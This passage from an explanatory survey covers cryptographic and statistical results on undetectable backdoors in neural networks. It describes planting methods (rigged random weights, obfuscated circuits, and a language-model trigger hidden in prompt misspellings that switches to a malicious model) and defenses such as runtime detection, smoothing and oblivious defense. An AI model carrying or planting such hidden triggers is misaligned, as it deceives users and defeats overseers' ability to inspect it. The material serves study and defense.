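As in the Fourier construction, the planter chooses the key first and then draws the table to fit it. This slightly favors tables with more possible keys. A table with twice as many keys is twice as likely to come up, because twice as many choices of z lead to it. If every table had the same number of keys, planted and honest tables would have exactly the same distribution. Most of the proof shows that the number of keys rarely strays far from its average, which gives the bound of about √(m/n) on the total variation distance, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

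The efficient test that nearly matches this bound sums the squares of all the numbers in A. In an honest table, the expected total is mn. In a planted table, each row has almost no component along z, so the expected total is about m lower. The total varies randomly by about √(2mn), which hides most of this difference when n is much larger than m.

The strength of the backdoor is roughly 2^(n/m), divided by √(nm) and by a factor that measures how much the later layers distort distances. Both guarantees therefore improve as the first layer compresses its input more. If the first layer reduces a million inputs (n) to a thousand numbers (m), √(m/n) is about 0.03 and 2^(n/m) is about 10³⁰¹.

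Within the range the theorem covers, the planter knows one of the many keys that a clean network would have had anyway, so a solver looking for signs of planting has very little to find. Examining the network's behavior on ordinary inputs would not help either, because the distributions of planted and clean networks are nearly the same.

The planter, by contrast, can easily show that they know a key z. Anyone can check z by running the network on all zeros and on z and seeing that the outputs almost match. Bogdanov and colleagues propose this as a way to prove who trained a model. It would also let the organizer of a hidden-rule challenge show that a solution exists. Because revealing z would let everyone use it, the organizer could instead give a zero-knowledge proof, which would convince others that the organizer knows z without disclosing it.

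### The sizes that were tested

A small version uses Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 grayscale pictures of clothing, each 28 by 28 pixels. Its network turns each picture into a list of numbers meant to capture what the picture shows. A simple classifier that used those lists was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for simple classifiers that used the raw pixels. In one example, the planted change to a picture of an ankle boot changed the network's output much less than switching to a picture of a different ankle boot did.

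The first layer of this network reduces 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and at that size the theorem guarantees little. It limits a detector's advantage to √(256/784), or about 0.57, and a detector with that advantage would be right 79% of the time if half the networks were planted. The true maximum may well be smaller, and the authors leave a precise estimate to future work. For a backdoor that makes Az very small, the sum-of-squares test alone has an advantage of about 0.16, because the backdoor lowers the sum by 256, compared with random variation of about 634.

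The guarantee about strength also fails at this size. Dividing 2^(784/256), about 8.4, by √(784 × 256), which is 448, gives roughly 0.02. This figure is only rough because the formula omits constant factors, but it is far below the 1 that a useful backdoor needs.

In a separate experiment, the researchers planted a much stronger key in a single random layer with 100 inputs and looked for a rival using several search methods. The table compares the size of Az for the planted key with the best results from three of these methods. Smaller values mean closer collisions.

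| Rows in A | Planted key | Three search methods |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.03 to 0.14 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.09 to 0.31 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.13 to 0.36 |

The planted key did better than the best search by a factor of more than 100 million in every case. A fourth method, LLL, is a standard algorithm for finding short lattice vectors. It does find the planted key if Az is small enough, so the planter can't make the backdoor as strong as they like. The paper reports tests of LLL with only up to 50 inputs. It predicts that rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic will defeat LLL beyond that, but doesn't prove it.

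Keys this strong fall outside the statistical guarantee. With 100 inputs there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible keys. In a clean network's table, a given key has about a 1 in 10¹⁰ chance of bringing one row this close to zero, and about a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of doing it for ten rows at once. A clean network would therefore almost certainly contain no such key, so a solver with unlimited time could find the planted key and conclude that someone had put it there.

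Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient solvers still couldn't tell the difference, but they leave the question open. They tested whether the rows of one planted table looked normally distributed, and every row passed. This is weak evidence, because the test was applied to each row separately, while the trace of planting is a direction that all the rows share.

The theorem shows that a backdoor can be both strong and almost invisible when the first layer compresses heavily. The experiments instead use small layers, where a thorough enough search would expose very strong keys, and show that standard search methods don't find them.

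### Image classifiers that are already trained

None of these proofs covers a network whose weights all come from ordinary training, because the distribution of those weights is unknown. Two papers from 2026 try to extend the sparse-PCA backdoor to such networks.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* supplies the missing distribution by adding randomness. The planter starts with a trained image classifier and adds random noise to some of the weights in its last layers. This noisy classifier serves as the clean model in the proof. The planted model has the same kind of noise, plus slightly more variation along secret directions that lead from the trigger to the planter's chosen answer. The paper proves that distinguishing the planted model from the noisy one is at least as hard as sparse PCA. The advantage of any efficient detector shrinks toward zero as the layers get wider, though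 again it need not become negligible.

The proof shows that the planted model is hard to tell from a noisy version of the original model, but does not show this for the original itself. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that ordinary training would not produce the noisy model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* had already answered this objection. The noise is too small to change the classifier's decisions, so a sound detector has to accept the noisy model as clean. Because the noisy and planted models are hard to tell apart, the detector must accept the planted one too.

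This is a good answer if the detector's job is to screen models for harmful behavior. It is less convincing for a hidden-rule challenge in which the clean models come straight from training, because the noise could reveal which model someone had altered. The claim that noise leaves decisions unchanged is also only approximately true, since the noisy and original classifiers agreed on 97.17% to 99.97% of inputs in tests.

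The researchers tested the backdoor on all nine combinations of three image classifiers and three standard image datasets. The classifiers were two convolutional networks (a small one and the larger ResNet-18) and a vision transformer (ViT-Small). On CIFAR-10, a dataset of everyday objects and animals, the trigger worked between 93.5% and 99.6% of the time. On the other two datasets, its average success rate ranged from 60.8% to 95.5%. Three existing detectors, which try to reconstruct the trigger, had an average advantage of only 0.12.

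A simpler check, measuring accuracy on ordinary images, might have worked better. The planted convolutional networks were on average 6 to 9 percentage points less accurate than the originals, while the noisy comparison models were within 0.2 points of the originals. A solver who knew what accuracy to expect could often have picked out the planted model. The theorem rules out any efficient test that keeps an advantage as networks grow, so these networks are apparently too small, or the planted signals in them too strong, for that limit to apply. The check would have been much less useful for the vision transformers, which lost at most 1.4 points.

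Any network that can tell two classes apart has some direction in its internal activity that separates them. Eggen and colleagues instead strengthen that direction in one layer, then compute a change to the input that pushes the activity along it. They argue that someone planting a behavior therefore doesn't need to add foreign structure to a network, because they can exploit what training has already put there.

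They conjecture undetectability but have no proof of it. The 2022 proof relies on a random secret direction, while their direction comes from the classes themselves, so a solver could estimate it. They suspect that detection is still hard, because trained weights already contain many strong directions that look like planted ones, but they can't yet say how strong the planted signal may be before detection stops being hard.

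The experiments tested ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and three collections of medical images, with 16 pairs of classes in all. The trigger made the backdoored networks label images of the first class as the second between 85% and 100% of the time. Neural Cleanse, a widely used detector, missed all 16 backdoors. But the clean networks often misclassified the same altered images too. For one pair of tissue types, the trigger's success rate was 96% in the clean network and 100% in the backdoored one, so the backdoor added almost nothing. For one pair of blood cell types, the backdoor raised the rate from 0% to 89%.

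The conjecture applies only to solvers who have no clean model to compare with and can't train one themselves. Many hidden-rule challenges don't meet that condition, including Jane Street's contest, whose first model was built on a public one.

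## Rules hidden by obfuscating the network

Backdoors in random weights work only in networks with a layer that training never changes. A more general method adds a rule to any trained network and then obfuscates the network, rewriting it so that it behaves the same but nobody can tell how it works by reading it. This method provides the broadest argument for a limit on hidden-rule recovery, because it works with any training procedure.

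### What an obfuscator guarantees

The proofs treat a network as a Boolean circuit, a set of AND, OR and NOT operations on bits. Ideally, someone with the full description of an obfuscated circuit could learn nothing more than they could by running it. Boaz Barak and six co-authors proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can achieve this for every circuit. They proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient algorithm with two properties:

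- **Same behavior:** the obfuscated circuit gives the same output as the original on every input.
- **Indistinguishability:** if two circuits have the same size and behave identically, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart with more than negligible advantage.

For example, one circuit might compute (a + b)² and another a² + 2ab + b². After obfuscation, nobody can tell which formula the programmer used.

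With unlimited time, an obfuscator could replace each circuit with the smallest one that computes the same function, breaking ties alphabetically. Both formulas would then become the same circuit. Finding the smallest circuit takes too long, so an efficient obfuscator needs another way to hide the difference. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2021 how to build one from well-studied hardness assumptions.

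Goldwasser and colleagues warned in 2022 that the guarantees of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) are too weak to make a backdoor white-box undetectable. The definition covers only circuits that behave identically, and a backdoored circuit behaves differently from a clean one on triggered inputs. Two later proofs overcome this limitation by combining iO with another cryptographic tool.

### Puncturable functions

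A pseudorandom function F takes a secret key K and an input x, and returns bits that look random to anyone without the key. The function is puncturable if the owner of K can also make a punctured key that works for every input except one, x\*. The output at x\* still looks random to someone who has only the punctured key.

One standard construction arranges the outputs as the leaves of a tree. The key is a random string at the root. A generator expands it into two strings, one for each branch, and repeats this at every fork until each possible input has its own string. With three-bit inputs, the path to 101 runs through 1 and 10. To puncture the key at 101, the owner shares the strings at 0, 11 and 100 instead of the root string. These are enough to compute the other seven outputs, but not the output for 101. For n-bit inputs, a punctured key contains only n strings.

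### Changing one answer

Christiano and colleagues used puncturable functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) to prove that polynomial-size circuits are not "efficiently defendable". In their setting, the solver receives a circuit and one input and must decide whether someone has altered the circuit's output on that input.

The original circuit computes a pseudorandom function with a one-bit output. The planter chooses the function's key K, then receives a random input x\* and must flip the circuit's output on x\*. The proof compares three circuits, each obfuscated before the solver sees it.

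| Circuit | Contents before obfuscation | Answer at x\* | Answer at any other x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The full key K | F(x\*) | F(x) |
| Intermediate | The key punctured at x\*, and the stored bit F(x\*) | F(x\*) | F(x) |
| Altered | The key punctured at x\*, and the opposite bit | 1 − F(x\*) | F(x) |

Nobody ever gives the solver the intermediate circuit. It serves only to link the other two:

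1. **A random input and x\* look alike beside the original circuit.** The planter chose K before receiving x\*, which is itself random, so the two cases have exactly the same distribution.
2. **The original and intermediate circuits look alike.** They give the same answer to every input, so iO hides the difference between them. The sizes must match too, but adding idle gates to the smaller circuit takes care of that.
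3. **The intermediate and altered circuits look alike.** They differ only in the stored bit. Suppose a solver could tell them apart. Then someone with only x\* and the punctured key could build a circuit around a guess at F(x\*), obfuscate it, and use the solver to check the guess. But F(x\*) looks random to anyone with only the punctured key, so no efficient solver can do this.

The solver's total advantage is at most the sum of its advantages at each step, and that sum is still negligible. So no efficient solver can do noticeably better than tossing a coin.

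The proof needs both obfuscation and puncturing. Without obfuscation, a solver could read the circuit and see the exception for x\*. If the key weren't punctured, the altered circuit would still contain the full key, and iO doesn't rule out a solver using it to work out F(x\*).

### Holding the trigger without recognizing it

The solver in this proof has both the complete circuit and the trigger, and still can't tell that the input is a trigger. The earlier backdoors don't hide this from someone who has a triggered input. With a signature backdoor, that person can run the checker and see it accept, and with the Fourier backdoor, one matched pair of inputs reveals the key. In a hidden-rule challenge built on the circuits of Christiano and colleagues, a solver who guessed the right answer couldn't recognize it.

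This result shows that no efficient method works on every circuit of polynomial size, but it leaves open how well methods work on the networks people actually train. The circuit in the proof is also unusually favorable to the planter, because its answers look random and nobody has any idea what the right answer at x\* should be. A bank, by contrast, has some idea of whether its network should approve an applicant with no income and large debts.

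The protection also depends on keeping K secret. Christiano and colleagues point out that a solver who had K could easily detect the trigger by computing F(x\*) and comparing it with the circuit's answer. A solver with unlimited time could find K by trying every key until one matched the circuit on almost every input.

### From circuits to useful networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al.) extends this kind of argument to networks that do useful work. An honest trainer trains a network by any method, converts it to a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit, and converts it back to a network. The planter does the same but adds a backdoor just before the obfuscation.

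In the loan example, the trigger would go in the least significant digits of the numbers in an application. It has two parts, a secret string s and a digital signature on the rest of the application. The circuit stores G(s) rather than s, where G is a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random string into one twice as long that still looks random. For each application, the circuit applies G to the string in the least significant digits and compares the result with the stored value. It gives the planter's chosen answer if they match and the signature is valid, and the trained network's answer otherwise.

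The proof again uses an intermediate circuit, which stores a truly random string r in place of G(s):

- **The backdoored and intermediate circuits look alike**, because no efficient algorithm can tell G(s) from a random string.
- **The intermediate and clean circuits look alike**, because they almost certainly behave identically. If s has 128 bits, G has at most 2¹²⁸ possible outputs, while there are 2²⁵⁶ strings of the length of r. The chance that any input could produce r is therefore at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. If none can, the backdoor never fires, and iO hides the difference between the circuits.

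A signature checker alone wouldn't work in this proof. Valid signatures exist even though they are hard to find, so a circuit with a checker never behaves exactly like a clean one. The signature's purpose is to make the backdoor non-replicable. Without it, anyone who saw one triggered application could copy s into others.

Kalavasis and colleagues also explain why a simpler lock would fail. The planter could hide a hard logical puzzle in each version of the network, choosing one with a solution for the backdoored version and one without a solution for the clean version. Experts believe no efficient algorithm can solve every such puzzle, but a detector needs to succeed only on the puzzles the planter uses. The planter therefore needs puzzles that are hard on average, which pseudorandom generators provide.

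Unlike the circuit with one altered answer, this backdoor is easy to recognize once a trigger leaks. The clean network's output barely changes when only the low-order digits of an application change, so a bank with one triggered application could recognize the backdoor by altering those digits slightly and seeing the decision flip.

### Converting a network to a circuit and back

A circuit works on bits, so to convert a network with continuous inputs to a circuit, the trainer keeps only the first k binary digits of each input. The error is at most L/2ᵏ, where L bounds how quickly the output can change as the input changes. If L is 100 and k is 20, the error is below 0.0001.

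Converting the circuit back to a network is harder. A bit jumps from 0 to 1, but the output of a ReLU network can't jump, so the network may misread a bit when the input is close to the point where the bit changes. The construction therefore makes 2n + 1 slightly shifted copies of an input that has n numbers, so that more than half of them are far enough from every jump to be read correctly. It then runs the obfuscated circuit on each copy and takes the median result. For a picture with 784 pixels, the circuit has to be evaluated 1,569 times.

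Text has no low-order digits, so to trigger a language model, the planter hides s in the wording of a prompt. In the paper's example, a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and a common misspelling stands for 1. A 128-bit secret would then need 128 words that each have a common misspelling. The delivered model contains both an honest and a malicious language model, and switches to the malicious one when it finds s in the prompt.

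This version of the result is weaker because Kalavasis and colleagues assume that a suitable way to hide messages in prompts exists, but don't build one. They also leave out the signature and the guarantee of non-replicability that comes with it.

Users might be able to disable either kind of trigger without finding it, by adding a little noise to numerical inputs or by having another language model correct typos in prompts. The paper predicts that planters could modify the backdoors to survive such defenses.

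### The clean models must be obfuscated too

These proofs show that a planted network is hard to tell from a clean one when the trainer has obfuscated both. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the clean models are contrived, because even an honest trainer must deliver a network built around an obfuscated circuit. A solver who expected an ordinary trained network would notice the difference immediately, as Alex did with the MD5 puzzle.

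The definition of iO covers only circuits of equal size, so an honest trainer would have to pad the clean circuit to match the planted one, which makes the clean models even stranger. For a language model, the padding would need as many idle gates as a second model would take up.

Kalavasis and colleagues argue that trainers have honest reasons to obfuscate. Obfuscation could let a company release a model for others to run on their own computers without revealing its design or exposing private training data through its weights. They compare this to Microsoft distributing Office as machine code and keeping the source code to itself. If companies routinely obfuscated their models, finding an obfuscated network would not suggest that anyone had planted a rule.

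The organizer of a hidden-rule challenge could create the same situation by obfuscating every model, planted or clean. If the organizer obfuscated only the planted ones, solvers could pick them out immediately. Solvers still couldn't efficiently find a trigger, because they would need both a string that G turns into the stored value and a valid signature.

The later work therefore addresses the 2022 warning by adding a pseudorandom generator, which lets the proof use an intermediate circuit that behaves like the clean one, and by making obfuscation part of the honest training procedure. But the original open question was about "natural training procedures", and no major training method today ends with this kind of obfuscation.

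### How far obfuscation is from practical use

Nobody can yet obfuscate a useful neural network with iO. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical". The best recent evidence of how much time and storage iO requires comes from Machina iO, an Ethereum Foundation team trying to build a working obfuscator. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a newsletter article about the team, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. Four bits allow only 16 inputs, so a 16-row table could compute the same function. By comparison, a small grayscale picture of 784 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, has 6,272 bits.

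In *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, Suegami (2025) said that the team's Diamond iO prototype encrypted only a stored key, not the whole circuit, and that its settings might provide less security than assumed.

Researchers have greatly improved parts of the process. Many earlier designs started from functional encryption, in which a special key reveals the result of one chosen computation on encrypted data and nothing else. Turning this into iO required running the encryption algorithm inside itself for each bit of input. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) replaced that step with matrix multiplication, which they estimated was at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster. But decryption still takes almost all of the running time, and they write in the June 2026 revision that iO "remains far from practical".

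The team's plans show how much work is left. Suegami and Bottazzi (2025), in *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO*, describe the missing pieces as technically concrete, provided the security assumptions hold. PSE's 2026 roadmap, *Machina iO*, scheduled support for inputs of at least 64 bits for the third quarter and described this as the first practical iO "beyond lookup-table scale". A 784-pixel picture has about 98 times that many bits.

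Longer inputs also make security harder to prove. Jain and Jin note in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Mathematical Proofs of Equivalence* that the security proof for every general-purpose construction known at the time loses a factor exponential in the input length. Designers have to compensate with larger parameters, which slow the obfuscated network. This is a serious problem for networks that take images or long prompts as input.

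There is no known reason why obfuscation must always add this much overhead. Lu, Mazor and colleagues prove in *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation* that, under a standard assumption, an efficient obfuscator must add on the order of s/log s gates to some circuits with s gates. For a million gates, that is about 50,000 extra gates, or 5%, ignoring constant factors. This is a minimum, and nobody knows how close a secure obfuscator could get to it.

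A planter who wanted to hide a rule today could use informal obfuscation, such as rearranging the network or adding misleading parts. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest exploring such methods to make their backdoors practical. These methods might defeat every current tool, but nobody has proved that a better tool would fail.

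## When detection or removal is provably possible

The impossibility proofs apply when the solver must judge a network without a particular input to examine, or when the network is complex enough to contain cryptography. Some methods provably succeed when the solver has a particular input to judge and the network comes from a simple enough class. These guarantees hold against every planter, including one who knows exactly which method the solver will use.

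### Judging one input

Searching a whole network for triggers can be very hard even when they aren't hidden with cryptography. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers a common backdoor for image classifiers, a small patch of fixed pixels that produces the planter's chosen answer whatever the rest of the image shows. Deciding whether a ReLU network has such a patch is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class of problems that experts believe is larger than NP, the class whose solutions are easy to check. Even after guessing the right patch, a solver would have to confirm that it works on every possible image.

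A solver who has to judge only one given input avoids this search. Christiano and colleagues study this task, runtime detection, as a game:

1. The planter, who knows the solver's method, chooses a clean function f from an agreed class and a distribution of inputs.
2. A referee draws a trigger x\* at random from that distribution.
3. The planter chooses a second function f\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f at x\*, but it may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
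4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the solver either f with a fresh random input, or f\* with x\*.
5. The solver accepts or rejects the input.

The solver sees the function's full description and can draw more random inputs labeled by that function. In the loan example, the bank has a network and one application, and must decide whether someone has altered the network's answer to it, which a random guess would get right half the time.

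### Why the trigger must be random

The order of the first three steps matters. Suppose each network in the class approves exactly one application. A planter who knew x\* in advance could delete a backdoor instead of adding one, by choosing a clean network that approves only x\* and a planted one that approves only some other random application. In both cases the solver would almost always see a network that approves one random application, together with an unrelated application that it refuses, so no solver could tell the cases apart.

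This trick fails when the referee draws x\* after the planter has fixed f. If all applications are equally likely, the planted network must almost always be the one that approves x\*, so the solver can reject any application that the network approves.

This rule is also the main way the game differs from real hidden-rule challenges, where planters choose their own triggers, such as a password or the digits of pi. Signature backdoors don't fit the game either, because a random input almost never contains a valid signature.

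### Detection by retraining

How well the solver can do depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which measures how flexible its functions are. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, the class of rules that approve everyone whose income is above some threshold has a dimension of 1. Some of these rules approve a given applicant and others refuse them, but with two applicants, no rule approves the poorer and refuses the richer. A class that can produce every possible pattern of answers to 1,000 particular applications has a dimension of at least 1,000.

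Christiano and colleagues prove that a solver with unlimited computing time can win almost always if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, and not otherwise. The solver tries to work out what the clean function would have answered:

1. Draw m − 1 random inputs and label them with the suspect network.
2. Use only those examples to predict the answer to the input in question.
3. Repeat with fresh samples, and reject the input if most of the predictions disagree with the network.

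A prediction method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth errs at most d/m of the time when given a sample of size m, so larger samples give better predictions. But the labels come from a network that may contain planted behavior, and a larger sample is more likely to include an altered answer. Setting m just above 1/(5ε) keeps the chance of this to at most one in five for each sample, and the majority vote corrects for the bad samples.

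Suppose d is 1,000 and ε is 10⁻⁶. Then 1/(5ε) is 200,000, so each retrained model uses that many examples and errs at most 0.5% of the time. The proof bounds false alarms at about 1% and missed triggers at about 2%, which gives a win rate of roughly 98.5%. With 2,000 retrained models, bad samples add less than 0.01% to the chance of missing a trigger.

The guarantee weakens quickly if the planter may alter more answers. For a class of dimension 1,000:

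| Largest share of answers altered (ε) | Win rate this method guarantees | Limit for any method |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 85% | 99.5% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 50% | 95% |
| 10⁻³ | 50% | 50% |

The limits in the last column come from a planter who concentrates on 1,000 inputs with unrelated answers and changes one of the answers. The other answers then don't help determine what the changed answer should be.

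A rarer trigger makes this game easier for the solver, even though the trigger itself is harder to guess. The method is therefore a poor way to search for triggers. In the worked case, a solver who screened a million ordinary inputs would expect to encounter at most one altered answer. On a clean network, the same screening could produce up to 10,000 false alarms.

The prediction method also takes exponential time, and modern networks are very flexible. Kaneko notes that the VC dimension of a class of networks is at most polynomial in the number of weights, but a polynomial bound still allows very large values. For a VC dimension of one billion, the same 98.5% guarantee would require an ε of 10⁻¹² and 200 billion examples per retrained model.

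### Fast learning gives fast defense

A class is efficiently PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some polynomial-time algorithm can learn any function in it from random labeled examples, to any chosen accuracy and confidence. For such a class, the solver can replace the slow prediction method with the learning algorithm and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged. For example, training about 700 models that are each wrong at most 0.5% of the time is enough to win 97% of the time. ε must be small enough that most samples of the size the learning algorithm needs contain no altered answers.

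If a class of networks is simple enough to learn efficiently, nobody can use it to hide a rare altered answer from a solver who has the randomly chosen trigger. This result does not apply to the circuits in the obfuscation proof, because their class is too complex to learn. Kaneko's theorem about rules planted through training data has a similar limit, since one of its assumptions fails for any class that contains one-way functions.

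Defense doesn't always require learning. Christiano and colleagues describe a class of functions with random answers, each with one hard-coded exception. No efficient algorithm can learn such a function from examples, but a solver who reads its description can check whether the given input is the exception. The example is contrived, and they have not found a natural class that can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently. Logical circuits of modest size with very few layers are a candidate, but whether they qualify is an open question.

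### Reading the path through a decision tree

Decision trees offer a more natural case in which defense is faster than learning. Evaluating a tree means checking one input bit at each fork, going left for 0 and right for 1, until reaching a leaf that holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely and no bit is checked twice on a path, a leaf k forks down receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the inputs, so the planter needs a long path to change the answer to one rare input without changing the answers to many others.

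The solver therefore looks only at the depth of the leaf that the given input reaches. Suppose the tree has at most s leaves and the solver wants to be wrong at most a fraction δ of the time. The rule is to reject the input if its leaf receives no more than δ/s of all inputs. This works for two reasons:

- **On a clean tree, false alarms are rare.** There are at most s leaves, so all the leaves with a share of δ/s or less together receive at most δ of the inputs.
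- **On a planted tree, the trigger's leaf is almost always deep.** Consider all inputs that end at the same leaf as x\* in both the clean tree and the planted one. The trees disagree on every one of these inputs, so their share can't exceed ε. That share is at least 2 to the power −(k + k\*), where k and k\* are the depths of the two leaves. If the clean leaf is shallow, which is likely for a random trigger, the planted leaf must be deep.

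With 1,000 leaves and a δ of 1%, the solver rejects any input whose leaf is at least 17 forks down, and the proof requires ε to be below 10⁻¹⁰. A balanced tree with 1,000 leaves is only about 10 forks deep.

This check needs no examples or retraining and takes about as long as evaluating the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call it a mechanistic defense because it depends on how the tree arrives at its answer. In a hidden-rule challenge, it would also reveal something about the rule, since the long path lists the bits that trigger it. A solver could list every deep leaf without having a trigger, though clean trees can have deep leaves too. The proof assumes that the input bits are independent, which is rarely true of real data.

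A similar check for logical formulas would look at every AND and OR gate and flag an input if it gives some gate a combination of signals that random inputs rarely produce. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. In a four-bit version, the clean formula is x₃x₄, where writing bits side by side means AND. The planter wants to change the answer only for the input 1110. The direct way is

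x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₃x₄,

where ∨ means OR. With 30 bits, the first part of such a formula would be x₁x₂…x₂₉, which is true for about one random input in 500 million, so the check would easily expose the trigger. Read's formula computes the same function in a different way:

((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃.

Here each bracket is often true just because x₄ is 1. Each possible combination of signals reaches each gate on at least one in eight random inputs, however many bits the formula has, so the trigger doesn't produce an unusual combination at any single gate. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a solver might first rewrite the formula in a more revealing form, but they don't give a general method for doing this.

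### Averaging over noisy copies

A bank may not need to know what a hidden rule is if it can stop the rule from working. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this kind of removal to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. They credit the analogy to Or Zamir, a co-author of the 2022 backdoor paper. In a hidden-rule challenge, though, a solver who removed the rule this way would still not know what it was.

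One way to neutralize a backdoor is randomized smoothing. The bank adds random noise to an application many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and averages the outputs. An application and a slightly altered version of it produce similar noisy copies, so their averages are similar too. For a network h with outputs between −1 and 1, Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that the smoothed network h̃ satisfies

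|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) ‖x − x′‖,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and e√2 is about 3.84. This holds for every network, however maliciously someone designed it, and the number of noisy copies needed doesn't grow with the size of the input.

The drawback is a loss of accuracy. If the correct answer changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the inputs are spread evenly over some region, smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√n to the average error, where n is the number of input coordinates. If n is 10,000, L is 0.001 and σ is 1, the error rises by at most 0.2, and any change to the input shorter than about 0.065 moves the output by at most 0.25. But the Fourier backdoor for an input of this size could use a key of length 20. The same protection against that key would require a σ of about 308, which would raise the bound on the added error to about 62. That bound is useless for outputs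 between −1 and 1. Smoothing may do better in practice than these bounds suggest, and the bank can measure the smoothed network's accuracy directly.

A planter who knows σ can also prepare for it. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes, which allow a message to survive some damage, would let a signature backdoor work despite the noise. The planter could instead pick one application and corrupt the network's answers to everything near it. The network would then give the same wrong answer for nearly all the noisy copies, while its overall accuracy would barely change.

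This last attack also exploits a gap in the standard certificate for smoothing. *Backdoors in ML*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Alam and Saalmann (2026), describes a 2019 theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter for smoothing by majority vote. If a share p of the noisy copies gets the winning answer, no change to the input shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. This distance is about σ when p is 84%, and it falls to zero as p approaches one half. The certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable, so if nearly all the noisy copies got the same wrong answer, that answer would get a strong certificate.

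### Removal without detection

Oblivious defense, the method of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, avoids the corrupted neighborhood around an input by querying the network at ordinary random inputs instead of nearby ones. Vafa's lecture slides, *Backdoors in ML* (2026), illustrate the idea with a calculator that occasionally makes mistakes. To find 595 + 1431, one computes (595 + r) + (1431 − r) for several random values of r and takes the most common result, which avoids relying on the one calculation that might be faulty.

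The same approach works for a network if the correct answers follow a nearly linear rule. To get a clean answer for an input x\*, the bank picks two random inputs on a line through x\* and extrapolates from the network's answers to them. If the inputs are 3 and 5 units from x\* in the same direction and the answers are 16 and 20, the answer at x\* should be 10. The bank repeats this on other lines and takes the median of the results. It never uses the network's answer at x\*, so a backdoor there has no effect.

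The two inputs must each look like a typical random input. Suppose the inputs fill a 100-dimensional ball and x\* is at its center. Most random inputs lie near the surface, so the method mostly picks points there. Only one random input in 2¹⁰⁰ falls within half a radius of the center, so a planter could corrupt that inner region without noticeable loss of accuracy. Points picked evenly along a line from the center to the surface would land in that region half the time.

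The number of queries doesn't depend on n, whereas fitting a linear rule from scratch requires more labeled examples as n grows. But extrapolation magnifies small errors, so with 100 coordinates, guaranteeing an answer within 0.1 requires a network accurate to within 0.00005 on most inputs. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, an improved version slows the error's growth from roughly n to n⁰·⁹ and prevents the planter from biasing the average answer.

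The loss is worse for curved rules and partly unavoidable. In a 1,000-dimensional ball of radius 1, the function 1 − ‖x‖² is typically about 0.002 but equals 1 at the center. A network that always returns 0 would look accurate whether the correct rule was this function or the constant 0. Querying the network and collecting random labeled examples would not reveal whether the correct value at the center is 0 or 1.

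Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show how to clean an entire model when the inputs are lists of +1s and −1s. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the coordinates. Suppose every parity in the correct rule has a weight of at least τ. If the network is accurate enough, the planter can't have shifted any weight far enough to hide one of these parities or add a false one. The solver finds the parities with large weights by querying the network, estimates their weights from trusted examples, and builds a new model from them. The new model is almost completely independent of the planter's choices.

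This covers some useful rules, such as shallow decision trees, but the accuracy requirement is strict. For trees of depth 7 on 128 input variables, τ is 1/64, and the original network can be wrong on only about two inputs in a million.

Unlike the detection game, oblivious defense works even if the planter chooses x\*, and it requires only black-box access. But the correct answers must have a known, simple form, and the inputs must follow a known distribution. Some restriction of this kind is necessary. A 2009 result by Vitaly Feldman implies that, if the inputs may follow any distribution, querying a network is no more useful in general than having random labeled examples, so the bank could just as well train a new model.

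Vafa lists as an open question whether natural language has any such structure. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) describes a system that automatically finds ways to rewrite a calculation as several random ones, including for the sigmoid function, a common component of neural networks. This may extend self-correction to more calculations, but the sigmoid has a short formula and is much simpler than the task a whole language model learns.

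### Certifying the randomness

A client can also try to prevent planting during training. The Fourier and collision backdoors both depend on rigged random numbers, so a client could block them by making sure that the numbers are genuinely random. Goldwasser and colleagues listed three ways to do this in 2022:

- The client supplies the random numbers.
- The trainer proves that they drew the numbers correctly.
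- Several servers generate the numbers together, using a protocol that works as long as at least one of them is honest.

In each case the trainer must also prove that they used those numbers and followed the agreed procedure. Cryptographers can make such proofs short and quick to check, but producing one takes much more work than the training itself. Vafa said in April 2026 that there was "still a long way to go" before this would be practical for large models.

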